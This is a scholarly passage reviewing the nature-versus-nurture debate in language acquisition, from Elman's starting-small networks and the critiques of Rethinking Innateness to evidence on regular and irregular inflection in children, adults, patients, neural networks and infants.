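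Bates and colleagues accepted that some regions of cortex are better suited than others to certain tasks from the start. Tissue that normally handles touch will form visual maps when researchers move it to a visual region, but it keeps producing the chemicals typical of its original location. They thought these initial differences were far too coarse to contain a grammar.

### Starting small

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who receives only grammatical sentences, in virtually any order, cannot reliably work out the grammar for most interesting classes of language. Adults rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, so many linguists concluded that children must already know a good deal about grammar. Elman (1993) responded in *Learning and development in neural networks*, the best-known case for innate timing, by proposing that immaturity might also help.

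Elman's recurrent network had failed to learn sentences with relative clauses until he trained it on simple sentences first. But children hear complex sentences from the beginning, and the child changes rather than the input. In a second experiment, Elman therefore used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory instead. For the first twelve passes through the training sentences, he wiped the context units, which held that memory, after every three or four words. Over the next three phases, of five passes each, he lengthened the interval to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven. In the last phase he stopped wiping them. By the end, the network predicted words as well as the one that had started with simple sentences.

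A network that remembers only three or four words cannot connect "boys" with a verb ten words later. In effect it learns from short stretches of speech, which are enough to teach it to distinguish nouns from verbs, singular from plural, and verbs that take an object from those that don't. It can then use these distinctions in longer sentences. When Elman trained a network on everything at once with a full memory, it found a partial solution that worked for some sentences, and its hidden states never separated these categories cleanly.

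Such a network has trouble recovering from a bad start because it keeps no record of past examples and each correction changes its weights only slightly, so it cannot jump from one hypothesis to a very different one. For the same reason, starting small helps only if the early examples contain the right distinctions, and can otherwise do harm. Suppose a network has to learn to turn on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the modeller at first leaves out the case in which both are on, the network learns to turn on when at least one is, and it usually cannot recover when the missing case appears.

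If the result had held up, a timetable for the growth of memory would have explained some of what nativists attribute to inborn grammar. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to reproduce the advantage of starting with simple sentences but could not. They used the same type of network and a similar grammar of 26 words, but in most versions they also restricted which nouns went with which verbs. For example, anyone could walk, but when "walk" took an object, the subject had to be human and the object had to be a dog. Six versions of the language differed in how far these restrictions applied in relative clauses. Half the networks started with simple sentences, and half trained from the start on a mixture in which 75 percent of sentences were complex.

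Over 240 runs, starting with simple sentences did not improve results in any of the six versions. It especially hindered learning in the version with no restrictions on meaning, which was the closest to Elman's. Among the versions with restrictions, starting with the full language helped more when all relative clauses obeyed the restrictions than when none had to. Rohde and Plaut had expected this, because a clause that fits its noun helps the network keep track of the noun.

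They also measured error differently from Elman and used larger starting weights, ranging from -1 to 1, whereas his stayed within 0.001 of zero. Elman's networks may have failed on the full language because of his settings rather than the language itself. In their fuller report, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) found that limiting memory was unnecessary too, and that both kinds of restriction hindered learning as the language became more like English.

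This removes the book's most striking example of innate timing but supports its larger claim, because the networks needed even less built in than Elman had thought. Rohde and Plaut pointed out that Gold's proof allows sentences to arrive in almost any order. If some sentences are reliably more common than others, a learner that predicts the next word can treat the repeated absence of an expected word as evidence that the word isn't allowed there. They concluded that neither Gold's theorem nor the lack of correction implies an inborn mechanism specific to language. Marcus (1999), in a reply with the same main title, asked whether such networks really remove the need for such a mechanism, a question that tests on a language of 26 words cannot settle.

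### What the models take for granted

Marcus had already attacked the book directly in *Can connectionism save constructivism?* (1998). The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children build new kinds of representation through learning. On this view, which Marcus calls constructivism, children learn that objects continue to exist when hidden, rather than being born knowing it. Nobody had explained in computational terms how a learner could do this, and Elman and his co-authors thought that networks might show how. Marcus argued that their models depended on representations the modellers had assumed from the start, and that the models could not develop abstract representations beyond these, for the reason he gave in his argument about the training space.

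Elman's grammar network illustrates the first charge. It receives speech already divided into words, with a separate unit for each, whereas a baby hears continuous sound and has to find the words. Marcus is right that this helps the network substantially. But the units do not encode which words are nouns, and the network learns that from the sentences. Whether it starts with an "innate representation" therefore depends on whether the input code counts as one. Elman and his co-authors locate knowledge in the network's weights, which are random at the start.

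The second charge matters more to the dispute over rules, because a network that has learned to sort familiar words into nouns and verbs still has no variable that any word can fill.

Marcus's alternative also fits well into the book's scheme. A register that can store any value, with a circuit that copies it, contains no knowledge of grammar and is part of the architecture. The evidence against inborn cortical representations therefore does not count against the idea that genes build such circuits. A person could accept nearly everything in *Rethinking Innateness* about genes and cortex and still believe that children are born able to manipulate symbols.

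### Does plasticity refute nativism?

In *What brains won't tell us about the mind*, the philosopher Richard Samuels (1998) questioned whether evidence about the cortex bears on nativism at all. He argued that Elman and his co-authors had made unwarranted assumptions about what nativists believe and how far neurobiology limits nativism. He distinguished nativism about tissue, the claim that genes destine a particular patch of cortex for grammar, from nativism about organisms, the claim that a person has an inborn endowment for grammar, wherever in the brain it ends up. The rewired ferrets are evidence against the first claim but not obviously against the second.

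Samuels cited a common definition under which genes determine a characteristic if every organism with the same gene variants develops it in all standard environments. Surgery that redirects the optic nerve creates a nonstandard environment, so its results cannot refute the claim that genes determine a characteristic in this sense.

Five of the book's six authors replied in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?* (Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues, 1998). They answered that nativism about tissue is common in scientific journals and textbooks. They argued that nativism about organisms is too vague to be useful, because it leaves out how genes lead to the result and because "standard environment" can stretch to cover almost anything. They also asked where inborn knowledge could be stored, if not in the connections between neurons.

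Samuels's argument is logically stronger, because an animal's response to surgery does not show what its genes would have produced without the surgery. But the definition he cites makes nativism too easy to defend. Every normal child comes to know that dropped objects fall, and by this definition that knowledge could count as innate even if each child learned it by watching. To disagree with Elman about grammar, a nativist must also claim that knowledge of grammar is not learned.

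Without that addition, the two sides are close. Elman (1999) calls an outcome innate if representations, architecture or timing significantly constrain it, given the input the environment can be expected to supply. Language could be innate in this sense without any inborn knowledge of grammar. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues also accepted that the line between architecture and representation could blur. A network might start with random weights but be built so that any activity drove them to the same final values. Experience would then only trigger knowledge that was already fixed. The group knew of no part of the cortex that develops this way at the level of cognition.

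### What each side counts as innate

Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, propose a clearer way to divide the field. Everyone accepts that a mind with no inborn structure could not learn, and sensible nativists accept that children learn a great deal. The two sides disagree about which learning systems are inborn. Empiricists think a few general-purpose systems account for nearly all learning, while nativists think people also have many inborn concepts, or inborn systems that specialize in particular subjects such as faces or number. By this standard, Elman and his co-authors are empiricists, though they deny it.

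Nativists disagree widely about what is innate. Jerry Fodor, who reviewed *Rethinking Innateness* critically, once held that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate, even "carburetor", though he later gave up this view. The linguist David Lightfoot defended the more common view that genes supply a Universal Grammar, a set of principles that all human languages share.

| | Innate | The part experience plays |
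|---|---|---|
| Elman and co-authors | Architecture and timing, seldom specific to one subject | Produces all higher-level knowledge, including grammar |
| Marcus | Machinery for manipulating variables | Supplies particular rules, such as stem + -ed |
| Lightfoot | Universal Grammar | Triggers the grammar of a particular language |
| Laurence and Margolis | Many concepts and specialized learning systems, alongside general ones | Supplies the rest, such as the concept of pasta |

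Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues distinguish between a system that is specific to a subject and one that is merely relevant to it. A recurrent network suits language because language comes in sequences, but the same network could learn other sequences, or tasks with no sequence at all. After years of processing speech, it may become specialized for it. Both sides can therefore agree that an adult has specialized machinery for language and that something inborn helped produce it, while disagreeing about whether the inborn part was already specialized.

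Laurence and Margolis think the evidence on plasticity favours nativists. Sur's ferrets developed some visual features in the auditory cortex, but not the further areas that normally process shape, speed and direction of motion. The wiring of the auditory cortex stayed largely the same. Sight and hearing may need similar early processing.

They also cite a study by Matthijs Verhage and colleagues, who bred mice whose neurons could not release the chemicals that carry signals between them. The mice died at birth, but by then their brains had developed the same regions, layers and main pathways as those of normal littermates. Experience cannot have shaped any of this. In people who have been blind since early childhood, a part of the visual cortex that normally locates objects by sight still does much the same job, becoming active when they locate sounds or touches on their fingers.

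These findings count against the idea that the cortex will perform whatever function its input demands. Elman and his co-authors came close to that idea when they called the cortex "an organ of plasticity". The findings are weaker evidence against the book's central claim, because the book allows architecture to be innate, and that includes regions, layers and pathways. A bias towards working out locations is also very different from knowledge about pronouns.

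### Are there inborn language areas?

In 1996, Elman and his co-authors doubted that language had well-defined borders in the brain at any age. That doubt now looks wrong for adults. Brain scans had often failed to find areas devoted to language, partly because researchers averaged over people whose brains are laid out differently. In 2011, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues located the language areas in each person separately and found regions that respond to language but not to mental arithmetic or other demanding tasks.

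That does not make the areas inborn. Elman and his co-authors pointed out that some brain areas respond to real words and to invented words that follow English spelling rules, but not to strings of letters that break them, and nobody thinks that genes contain the rules of English spelling. Cilibrasi (2026), in *Language acquisition*, develops this comparison with reading and explores the idea that language areas also emerge through early exposure and experience instead of being specified in advance. Reading shows that learning can produce a specialized area. But writing is a recent invention, while speech is old enough for evolution to have prepared the brain for it, so the comparison shows only that language areas could arise through learning.

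Such an account has to explain the case of EB, a boy who lost his left hemisphere to surgery at two and a half. He recovered much of his language within two years, and at fourteen it was close to normal. Brain scans showed that the language areas in his right hemisphere closely mirrored the usual ones on the left. Laurence and Margolis take this as evidence of a highly constrained plan. It could be a plan for language, or the two hemispheres could have matching regions whose architecture happens to suit language, as Bates and colleagues would expect. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence of what those regions do before a child has learned any language.

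## Is regular inflection a rule? Evidence from children, adults, patients and newer networks

English-speaking children have to learn -ed from other people's speech. The words-and-rules theory predicts that regular and irregular verbs will differ in kind in how children learn them, how adults use them and how brain damage affects them, while connectionists expect only differences of degree. Since 1988 researchers have tested these predictions and built much better networks. Getting networks to inflect real verbs correctly has proved much easier than getting them to treat invented verbs as people do, so it is important to judge the two separately.

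### How often children say "breaked"

Overregularizations such as "breaked" are so noticeable that they can seem more common than they are. In a 1992 monograph, Marcus, Pinker and four colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past tense forms in the spontaneous speech of 83 children and found a median overregularization rate of 2.5 percent. After an initial period without errors, the rate stayed low from the age of two into the school years. It did not rise and fall with the share of regular verbs in the parents' speech.

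This pattern would arise if memory usually supplied "broke" and the rule applied when memory occasionally failed. The 1986 model fits the pattern badly, because during the model's dip the regularized forms were stronger on average than the correct ones. A low average error rate is less of a problem for networks in general, since a single network need not make many errors. The average is also weak evidence about rare verbs, because children say common ones such as "went" and "got" far more often.

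Marcus and colleagues also argued that a child's first overregularization marks the moment the child acquires the rule. Adam's came during a three-month period in which his use of the regular past-tense ending, where English requires it, rose from 0 to 100 percent. McClelland and Patterson answered with a reanalysis by James Hoeffner. The 100 percent figure rested on eight observations, and over a six-month window around the same error, the rise was only from 24 to 44 percent. In the records of Adam, Eve and Sarah, the regular ending went from rare to fairly reliable over about a year. Knowing when the first error occurred did not improve Hoeffner's statistical account of that growth.

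Meaning also affected children's use of the past tense. They first used it mainly for sudden events with a result, such as dropping something, and gradually extended it to other kinds of events.

Pinker had described the discovery of the rule as an "epiphany", but the records show no sudden change. A defender could still say that children grasp the rule at once and then apply it unreliably for months. Recordings of speech cannot distinguish this account from a network's, because both predict the same gradual curve.

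### Graded judgments from adults

Prasada and Pinker found that resemblance to known verbs affects new irregular forms but not new regular ones, after subtracting people's ratings of the stems. McClelland and Patterson suspected that the subtraction had removed a real effect. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes avoided the problem in 2003 by inventing about 60 verbs that all sounded like ordinary English, such as "dize". In one experiment, people heard the verbs in a dialogue and supplied the past tense. In another, they also rated one regular form and one or two irregular ones. People produced a suggested irregular form more often than the regular one for only one verb, "chind", which they tended to leave unchanged. But their ratings of the regular forms varied with how similar-sounding verbs form their past tense, as connectionists had predicted.

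Albright and Hayes explained this with a model that *Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) describes as a large set of rules, some broader than others. One rule adds a separate syllable to stems ending in "t" or "d", as in "wanted". Another changes the vowel between "r" or "l" and a final "d", as in "read", "lead" and "breed". Both apply to an invented verb like "gleed". Each rule's confidence score depends on how many verbs it could apply to and how often it gives the correct past tense for them. Some narrow regular rules score higher than the broad ones, so some regular forms sound better than others.

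The similarity effect is therefore evidence against a single uniform rule, but not evidence for networks over rules. This model keeps only the variable from the traditional rule, since each of its rules specifies a few sounds and leaves the rest of the stem open.

Michael Ramscar found that meaning also affects which past tense people choose. When he asked for the past tense of "frink" without any context, most people preferred "frank". They still did after reading a story that suggested a kind of drinking, but they shifted towards "frinked" when the story suggested something like blinking. A rule that checks only whether a word is a verb cannot explain this shift by itself. The words-and-rules theory might explain it through memory, if a drinking story brings "drank" to mind and a blinking story does not.

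Ramscar's other result is harder for the rule theory to accommodate. Pinker and Prince had explained "flied out" by the verb's origin in a noun, but Ramscar found that whether people thought the verb came from a noun made no difference to whether they used the regular form. In earlier experiments, however, a verb's origin in a noun did predict the regular form and similarity of meaning did not, so neither side has a clear win on this point.

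### A rare default in German

In English, the default ending is also the most common one, so researchers turned to German to separate the two. German has five main ways of forming a plural, including adding no ending, and none of them applies to a majority of nouns. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez, 2020) cites a count in which 48 percent of nouns take -en, 27 percent -e, and only 4 percent -s.

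Marcus and colleagues argued in 1995 that -s is the default German plural ending because speakers use it when memory can't supply a plural, as with surnames, acronyms, shortened words and recent borrowings. If they were right, -s should be most acceptable on nouns that sound unlike any other German noun. They invented 24 one-syllable nouns, 12 that rhymed with real nouns and 12, such as "Plaupf", that did not. When 48 people rated the possible plurals in sentences, -s got the highest rating for 2 of the rhyming nouns and 7 of the others. It was the only ending that people rated higher on the non-rhyming nouns than on the rhyming ones, though -e had the highest rating overall.

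Later experiments gave much less consistent results. Some of the 1995 sentences presented the invented nouns as surnames, which always take -s in German, and McCurdy and colleagues suggest that this made -s seem more acceptable throughout. Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa tested several of the situations that supposedly call for the default and found consistently high use of -s only for surnames. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken". In 2016 Eugen Zaretsky and Benjamin Lange showed 585 people the 24 nouns without any sentence and asked for the plurals. They got far fewer plurals in -s, and the answers depended on the noun's gender, which should not affect a rule that applies to any noun.

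McCurdy and colleagues then asked 150 German speakers for plurals of the same nouns, presenting all of them as neuter. People used -s for 4 percent of the rhyming nouns and 6 percent of the others, a small difference in the direction Marcus had predicted. The difference was larger for -en, which they used for 25 percent of the rhyming nouns and 35 percent of the others. The popularity of -en is also surprising if speakers choose endings by frequency, because only about 3 percent of the neuter nouns in the team's dictionary data take it. German speakers extend plurals in ways that neither frequency nor resemblance readily explains, but no single German ending works like -ed in the words-and-rules theory.

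The linguist Charles Yang has proposed a different way for patterns to become rules. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, describe his tolerance principle as a limit on exceptions, beyond which a rule no longer extends to new words. If a rule could apply to N words, the number of exceptions e must satisfy

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the list of 4,039 English verbs that Kirov and Cotterell used, the limit is about 486. Only 168 of the verbs are irregular, so -ed passes easily. A child who knew 100 verbs could tolerate 21 exceptions. No German plural comes close to passing for all nouns at once, so a learner would have to divide the nouns into groups, for instance by gender or by final sound, and look for a rule within each.

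Under this principle, a rule still either extends freely or does not, but a language does not need one default for each inflection. The child's vocabulary also matters again, as it did for Rumelhart and McClelland, because a child whose verbs were half irregular could not yet have the rule. The principle does not by itself explain why some regular forms sound better to people than others.

### Patients who lose one kind of verb

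If regular and irregular forms come from separate mechanisms, brain damage should sometimes destroy one and spare the other. In 2002 Pinker and the neuroscientist Michael Ullman argued that it does, and McClelland and Patterson argued against them in the same journal issue. Pinker and Ullman linked each mechanism to a known memory system. They assigned irregular forms to the memory for facts and words, which relies heavily on the temporal lobes. The rule, they proposed, belongs to a system for skills and sequences in the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that also help control movement.

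Pinker and Ullman's best-known case was a patient with damage near the front of the left hemisphere, whose speech was halting and had little grammar. This patient produced the right past tense for 69 percent of irregular verbs, but only 20 percent of regular verbs and 5 percent of invented ones. Patients with damage further back, who speak fluently but struggle to find words, tend to have more trouble with irregular verbs. Pinker and Ullman also found that people with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, had more trouble with regular verbs, while people with Alzheimer's disease, which affects memory for words, had more trouble with irregular ones. Some people with Huntington's disease even added extra endings to regular verbs, as in "walkeded", but made no comparable errors on irregular verbs.

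McClelland and Patterson attributed some patients' greater difficulty with regular verbs to the verbs' sounds. Adding -ed usually makes a word harder to pronounce, whereas most irregular verbs just change a vowel. In the word list used with the best-known patient, regular past tenses ended in 2.0 consonants on average and irregular ones in 1.2. With Helen Bird and others, they found ten patients with halting speech who did better on irregular verbs, and retested them with regular and irregular verbs whose sounds were equally complex. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

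| | Irregular | Regular |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the past tense, unmatched verbs | 37 | 20 |
| Producing the past tense, matched verbs | 26 | 29 |
| Repeating the past tense, unmatched verbs | 68 | 47 |
| Repeating the past tense, matched verbs | 65 | 64 |

When patients read matched words aloud, they still did better on irregular verbs than on regular ones, at 41 against 27 percent. The researchers attributed the difference to irregular past tenses such as "ground" and "rose", which are easier to read because they are also names of things.

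Early reports on a British family in which some members have a defect in a single gene suggested that the affected members had special difficulty with regular endings. A later team tested them with a longer, better-matched list of verbs and found equal difficulty with regular and irregular verbs, along with many problems unrelated to grammar.

The opposite pattern, in which patients have more trouble with irregular verbs, cannot decide between the two theories because both predict it. Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg built a network in 1999 with one part for sound and one for meaning. Damage to the meaning part hurt irregular verbs most, because the network needed that part to identify the verb and hold back the regular pattern. Pinker and Ullman objected that this part was in effect a list of words, since it had one unit for each verb and no information about what the verb meant. That description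 is fair, and McClelland and Patterson themselves wanted the next model to represent meaning better. Pinker and Ullman also cited a patient who understood words but could not retrieve them, and who had trouble only with irregular verbs. Damage to a store of words explains that case more naturally than damage to meaning does.

The case for a separate rule therefore depends on patients who lose only regular verbs. But in ten patients selected because they showed this pattern, it disappeared when the regular and irregular verbs were matched for sound. Differences in sound do not explain the error "walkeded", however. Pinker and Ullman also cited recordings of the brain's electrical activity, in which a missing -ed produced a response like the one to grammatical errors, while a wrongly used irregular pattern produced a response like the one to odd words.

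But even firm evidence for a single mechanism would not necessarily favour networks. Kirov and Cotterell cite work by Linnaea Stockall and Alec Marantz, who dispute the separation between regular and irregular verbs and propose a single route that breaks every past tense into parts, including irregular ones.

### What the networks of the 1990s repaired

Meanwhile, most connectionists working on the faults of the 1986 model replaced its sound triples with a fixed template, which has separate units for each position in the word, and added one or more hidden layers. The template gave "slit" and "silt" distinct but related representations, but it limited how long a word the network could handle.

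Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman studied which conditions produce childlike errors. In *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, Plunkett reports simulations with four classes of artificial verbs, which took a suffix, changed a vowel, stayed the same or changed completely. By varying the size of each class and how often each verb appeared, they could change the network's default pattern and the errors it made. Sound cues, such as a final "t" or "d" on verbs that stay the same, improved its performance but did not eliminate the errors. Plunkett and Marchman also replaced the single dip in accuracy with a "micro" U-shape, in which accuracy on individual verbs falls and recovers at different times. This is a more realistic target than one collapse across all irregular verbs, but a simulation with invented verbs could not show that a network can learn English.

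Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach did use English. Their 1991 network had two hidden layers, as well as direct connections for copying the stem, which Prasada and Pinker later objected to. According to Ling's *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, it trained on 1,650 verbs for 24,000 passes and ended with 11 errors, all on irregular verbs. When MacWhinney and Leinbach tested it on 13 new irregular verbs, it got 9 wrong. Ling counts this against the network, but a person who had never heard those verbs would presumably regularize most of them too. More seriously, they didn't test it on new regular verbs, which the 1986 model had handled badly.

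MacWhinney and Leinbach had challenged their critics to produce a better symbolic model. Ling responded with a program that builds a decision tree for each sound of the past tense, and reported that it handled unseen verbs far better than the networks did. One reason was that the networks were worse at preserving the stem.

Mary Hare, Elman and Kim Daugherty showed that a network can learn a default inflection even if regular words are a minority. Irregular verbs mostly form tight clusters of similar-sounding words, such as "sing", "ring" and "spring", while regular verbs can sound like almost anything, so a network can learn to treat everything outside the clusters as regular. This counters the claim that networks extend only the most common pattern, at least for languages whose words are arranged this way. In Hebrew, regular and irregular nouns share the same sound patterns, yet speakers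 still give unusual nouns the regular plural. The network of Hare and colleagues also only chose among types of inflection. Some other process would have to copy the stem and attach the ending, which is the most important step for a theory meant to replace "stem + -ed".

### Nearly perfect on real verbs

Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem in 2018 with an encoder-decoder network, a design developed for machine translation. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the stem one sound at a time. Another, the decoder, writes the past tense one sound at a time and can use any part of the stem at each step. The input can have any length, and because the encoder preserves order, even two words made up of the same sound triples get different representations. The network has no built-in information about sound features, so it has to learn which sounds behave alike.

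The modellers trained the network on 80 percent of their 4,039 verbs and held back the rest, half for adjusting the model and half for a final test. It learned nearly all the training verbs, including 98 percent of the irregular ones. In the final test, it was 99 percent correct on new regular verbs, compared with the 1986 model's accuracy of about 67 percent on verb stems, as estimated by Pinker and Prince. It got only 29 percent of new irregular verbs right, and every error was a regularization such as "throwed". Most of the few it got right were words like "retold", whose base verb it had already learned. Its rare errors on regular verbs, such as "drooled" for "drawl" and "traud" for "try", were less like those people make.

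Kirov and Cotterell also trained one network on four verb forms at once, including the -s of "walks". It learned faster than a network trained on the past tense alone, apparently because the endings follow the same sound patterns. This answers Pinker and Prince's objection that networks would need to learn those patterns separately for each inflection. Other objections remain. The network cannot tell "write" from "right", because its input is only sound, and it showed no overall U-shaped curve. Some individual verbs did waver. On different passes through the training data, "cling" came out as "clinged", "clung" and "cling" before the network settled on the right form, although the data did not change.

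In 1988, Pinker and Prince proposed judging a successful network by asking why it has the structure it has. By that test, this network is a serious challenger to the rule account, because its designers took the architecture from machine translation and did not base it on the rule for -ed.

A network with high overall accuracy can still have specific weaknesses. Zhang (2026), in *When Irregularity Helps*, found that two transformers formed about 98 percent of Japanese past tenses correctly but erred unusually often on a class that makes up less than 1 percent of verbs. However, Zhang lists fewer than ten errors for each network, too few to support much of a conclusion.

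### Less like people on invented words

Accuracy on real verbs shows that a network has learned the language's patterns, but not whether it generalizes as people do. To test that, Kirov and Cotterell used the verbs that Albright and Hayes had invented. They ranked the verbs by how often people gave a particular past tense and by the probability the network gave it. The two rankings correlated at 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, slightly better than the rule-based model's 0.35 and 0.36.

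Those figures came from one trained network. Corkery and colleagues trained twenty that differed mainly in their random starting weights. All of them learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Each network may be better compared with one person than with the average of many, so they also trained fifty networks and pooled their answers. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but fell to 0.19 for irregular ones. The older rule-based model fitted best in six of eight comparisons with people's answers and ratings.

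The networks' wrong choices were at least plausible. They had learned which sounds take which version of the regular ending, and when they avoided the regular form, they usually picked an irregular form that Albright and Hayes had also thought of. But they preferred irregular forms too often, for four verbs where people did so for one. The networks matched people better on invented verbs only when training was too short for them to learn most real irregular verbs. After ten passes through the training data, the correlations were about 0.5, but the networks got only 6.5 percent of real irregular verbs right.

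These invented verbs all sounded ordinary, so they were an easier test than strange ones like "ploamph". The invented German nouns include some strange ones. McCurdy and colleagues trained 25 encoder-decoder networks on German plurals, and the networks formed the correct plural for 89 percent of the real nouns they had not seen. The next table compares the networks' answers on the 24 invented nouns with those of the 150 speakers, as percentages.

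| Ending | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, other nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45 | 45 | 68 | 92 |
| -en | 25 | 35 | 6 | 3 |
| -er | 17 | 7 | 22 | 3 |
| -s | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The most common plural for nouns of this kind is -e. The networks used it more often the stranger the noun was, but speakers did not. Marcus and colleagues were wrong about much of the human behaviour, but the networks' behaviour matches their 1995 prediction that a network would fall back on the most frequent pattern.

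Part of the mismatch may come from the training, because the networks learned one correct plural for each noun, whereas German speakers hear some nouns with plurals that vary by region. This could explain why speakers vary more than the networks, but it is harder to see how it would explain why the two respond in opposite ways to strange nouns.

### A Spanish pattern that people barely extend

Recent work on Spanish tests the reverse, whether networks extend an irregular pattern that people mostly do not extend. "Salir" (to leave) has the stem "salg-" in "salgo" (I leave) and throughout the present subjunctive, the forms used after phrases like "it is necessary that". The rest of the present tense has "sal-". About 7 percent of Spanish verbs alternate this way, and neither sound nor meaning explains why the "I" form shares a stem with the subjunctive.

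In 2015 Andrew Nevins and colleagues gave 107 Spanish speakers two forms of an invented verb and asked for a third. One of the two forms always contained the special stem, but people used it in only 33 percent of the answers where the pattern requires it. In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) tested transformers on the same items after training them on Spanish verbs, of which 10, 50 or 90 percent followed the irregular pattern. The transformers used the special stem 43 to 49 percent of the time. In no version did the choice of which verbs took the special stem agree significantly with people's choices.

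"Over-extend" may be too strong a word here. Each item offers two stems, so a network choosing at random would score about 50 percent. The transformers trained on the more natural mixtures scored close to that, while people clearly preferred the regular alternative.

The same team's *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) looked at each form separately. It compared five transformers that encoded grammatical labels, such as "first person singular", in different ways. Three ignored the order of the labels. With real verbs, these three grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive, as Spanish does, even when only a tenth of the training verbs had the pattern. With invented verbs and the same training mixture, they used the special stem in 79 to 88 percent of subjunctive forms but at most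 4 percent of "I" forms. People used it more for "I" forms (37 percent) than for subjunctive forms (27 to 29 percent). The other two transformers scored close to 50 percent, or chance, on every form.

The invented verbs alternated between consonants that never alternate in real Spanish, so this was a hard test. In Italian, which has a similar pattern, about 60 percent of speakers chose the special stem when the experimenters offered both forms. The 33 percent may therefore understate what Spanish speakers know. But the unusual consonants would not explain why the networks, which were given the same ones, made different errors from people.

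### Analogy in large language models

Some networks learn only from lists of verbs, whereas today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues examined how one such language model turns English adjectives into nouns by adding either -ity, as in "availability", or -ness, as in "selfishness". They fitted two older kinds of cognitive model to the language model's training data, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy with stored words, and checked which better predicted the language model's choices on new adjectives.

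Rules and analogy predicted the language model's choices equally well for types of adjective that nearly all take the same ending, but analogy did much better where usage varies. The model's choices also depended on how often individual words had appeared in its training data, which would not happen if it were applying a rule. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that analogy plays a larger part in these models than researchers had assumed. But their method can separate the two explanations only where English is inconsistent, and the regular past tense is one of the most consistent patterns in the language.

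## Extending a pattern to new items: infants, adults and trained networks

Invented verbs are an imperfect test of whether people can extend a relation to any item, because even "ploamph" shares sounds with real verbs. A repetition pattern is a cleaner test. In "ga ti ga" the third syllable is the same as the first, and the same relation holds in "wo fe wo", which shares no syllables with it. *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus et al., 1999) reported that babies pick up such patterns in about two minutes and recognize them in new syllables.

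Each baby sat on a parent's lap in a booth while a speech synthesizer played 16 three-syllable sentences, three times each. Half the babies heard an ABA pattern, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and half heard an ABB pattern, as in "ga ti ti". In the test, a light flashed at one side of the booth and a speaker behind it repeated a sentence made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe". The sentence kept repeating until the baby looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. Babies in such experiments usually look longer when something is unfamiliar, so a baby who has learned ABA should look longer during "wo fe fe".

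Two further experiments addressed simpler explanations. Babies might have learned a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants that some of the ABA sentences shared with the test sentences, so the team chose syllables for the second experiment that ruled this out. Babies might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one. Sixteen babies took part in each experiment, and the table gives their average looking times in seconds.

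| Experiment | Patterns | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern | Babies who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 | 9.0 | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, better-controlled syllables | 5.6 | 7.35 | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 6.4 | 8.5 | 16 of 16 |

A learner that only tracks how often one syllable follows another could not have done this, because none of the test syllables had occurred before. Marcus and colleagues also tried Elman's simple recurrent network, which failed because each new word had its own untrained unit, as Marcus had explained in 1998. They proposed that babies learn both by tracking statistics and by extracting rules that relate placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

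They left open whether the second ability is specific to language. In *science article*, a mailing-list message from that same week, Marcus added that nobody should conclude that seven-month-olds had "acquired syntax". Alhama and Zuidema (2019) point out in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* that the proposal describes the rule a baby ends up with but not how the baby learns it from the examples.

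### Networks that match the babies

Connectionists replied within months. McClelland and a colleague argued that the babies might recode the sounds before learning anything from them. Marcus had controlled for the features that distinguish consonants and vowels, but not for other properties, such as loudness. Babies might also hear each syllable as the same as or different from the one before. Every AAB sentence would then become "same, different" and every ABB sentence "different, same". A learner that only counted how often each of these sequences occurred could tell new AAB sentences from new ABB ones.

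This would explain the looking times, but a detector that signals "same" for any two matching syllables, even ones it has never received, already does most of what Marcus wanted a rule to do. The reply is therefore strongest if a network can learn the detector. Geiger and colleagues later showed that a network can learn it, provided that each item activates all the input units.

Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained a network to give one response when syllables repeated and another when they did not, and found that it could then classify new syllables. Marcus objected that they had "simply hidden" the rule in the training signal. In *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999), Seidenberg and Elman answered that giving a network feedback on a task does not put a rule into it. Marcus replied that the rule was in the external teacher, which had to apply "if x = y then output 1" to every pair of syllables.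 Both points are fair, since the trained network classified new syllables without the teacher but needed it to learn. No one tells a baby which syllables match, so the simulation shows that a network can learn the distinction but does not show how a baby would learn it.

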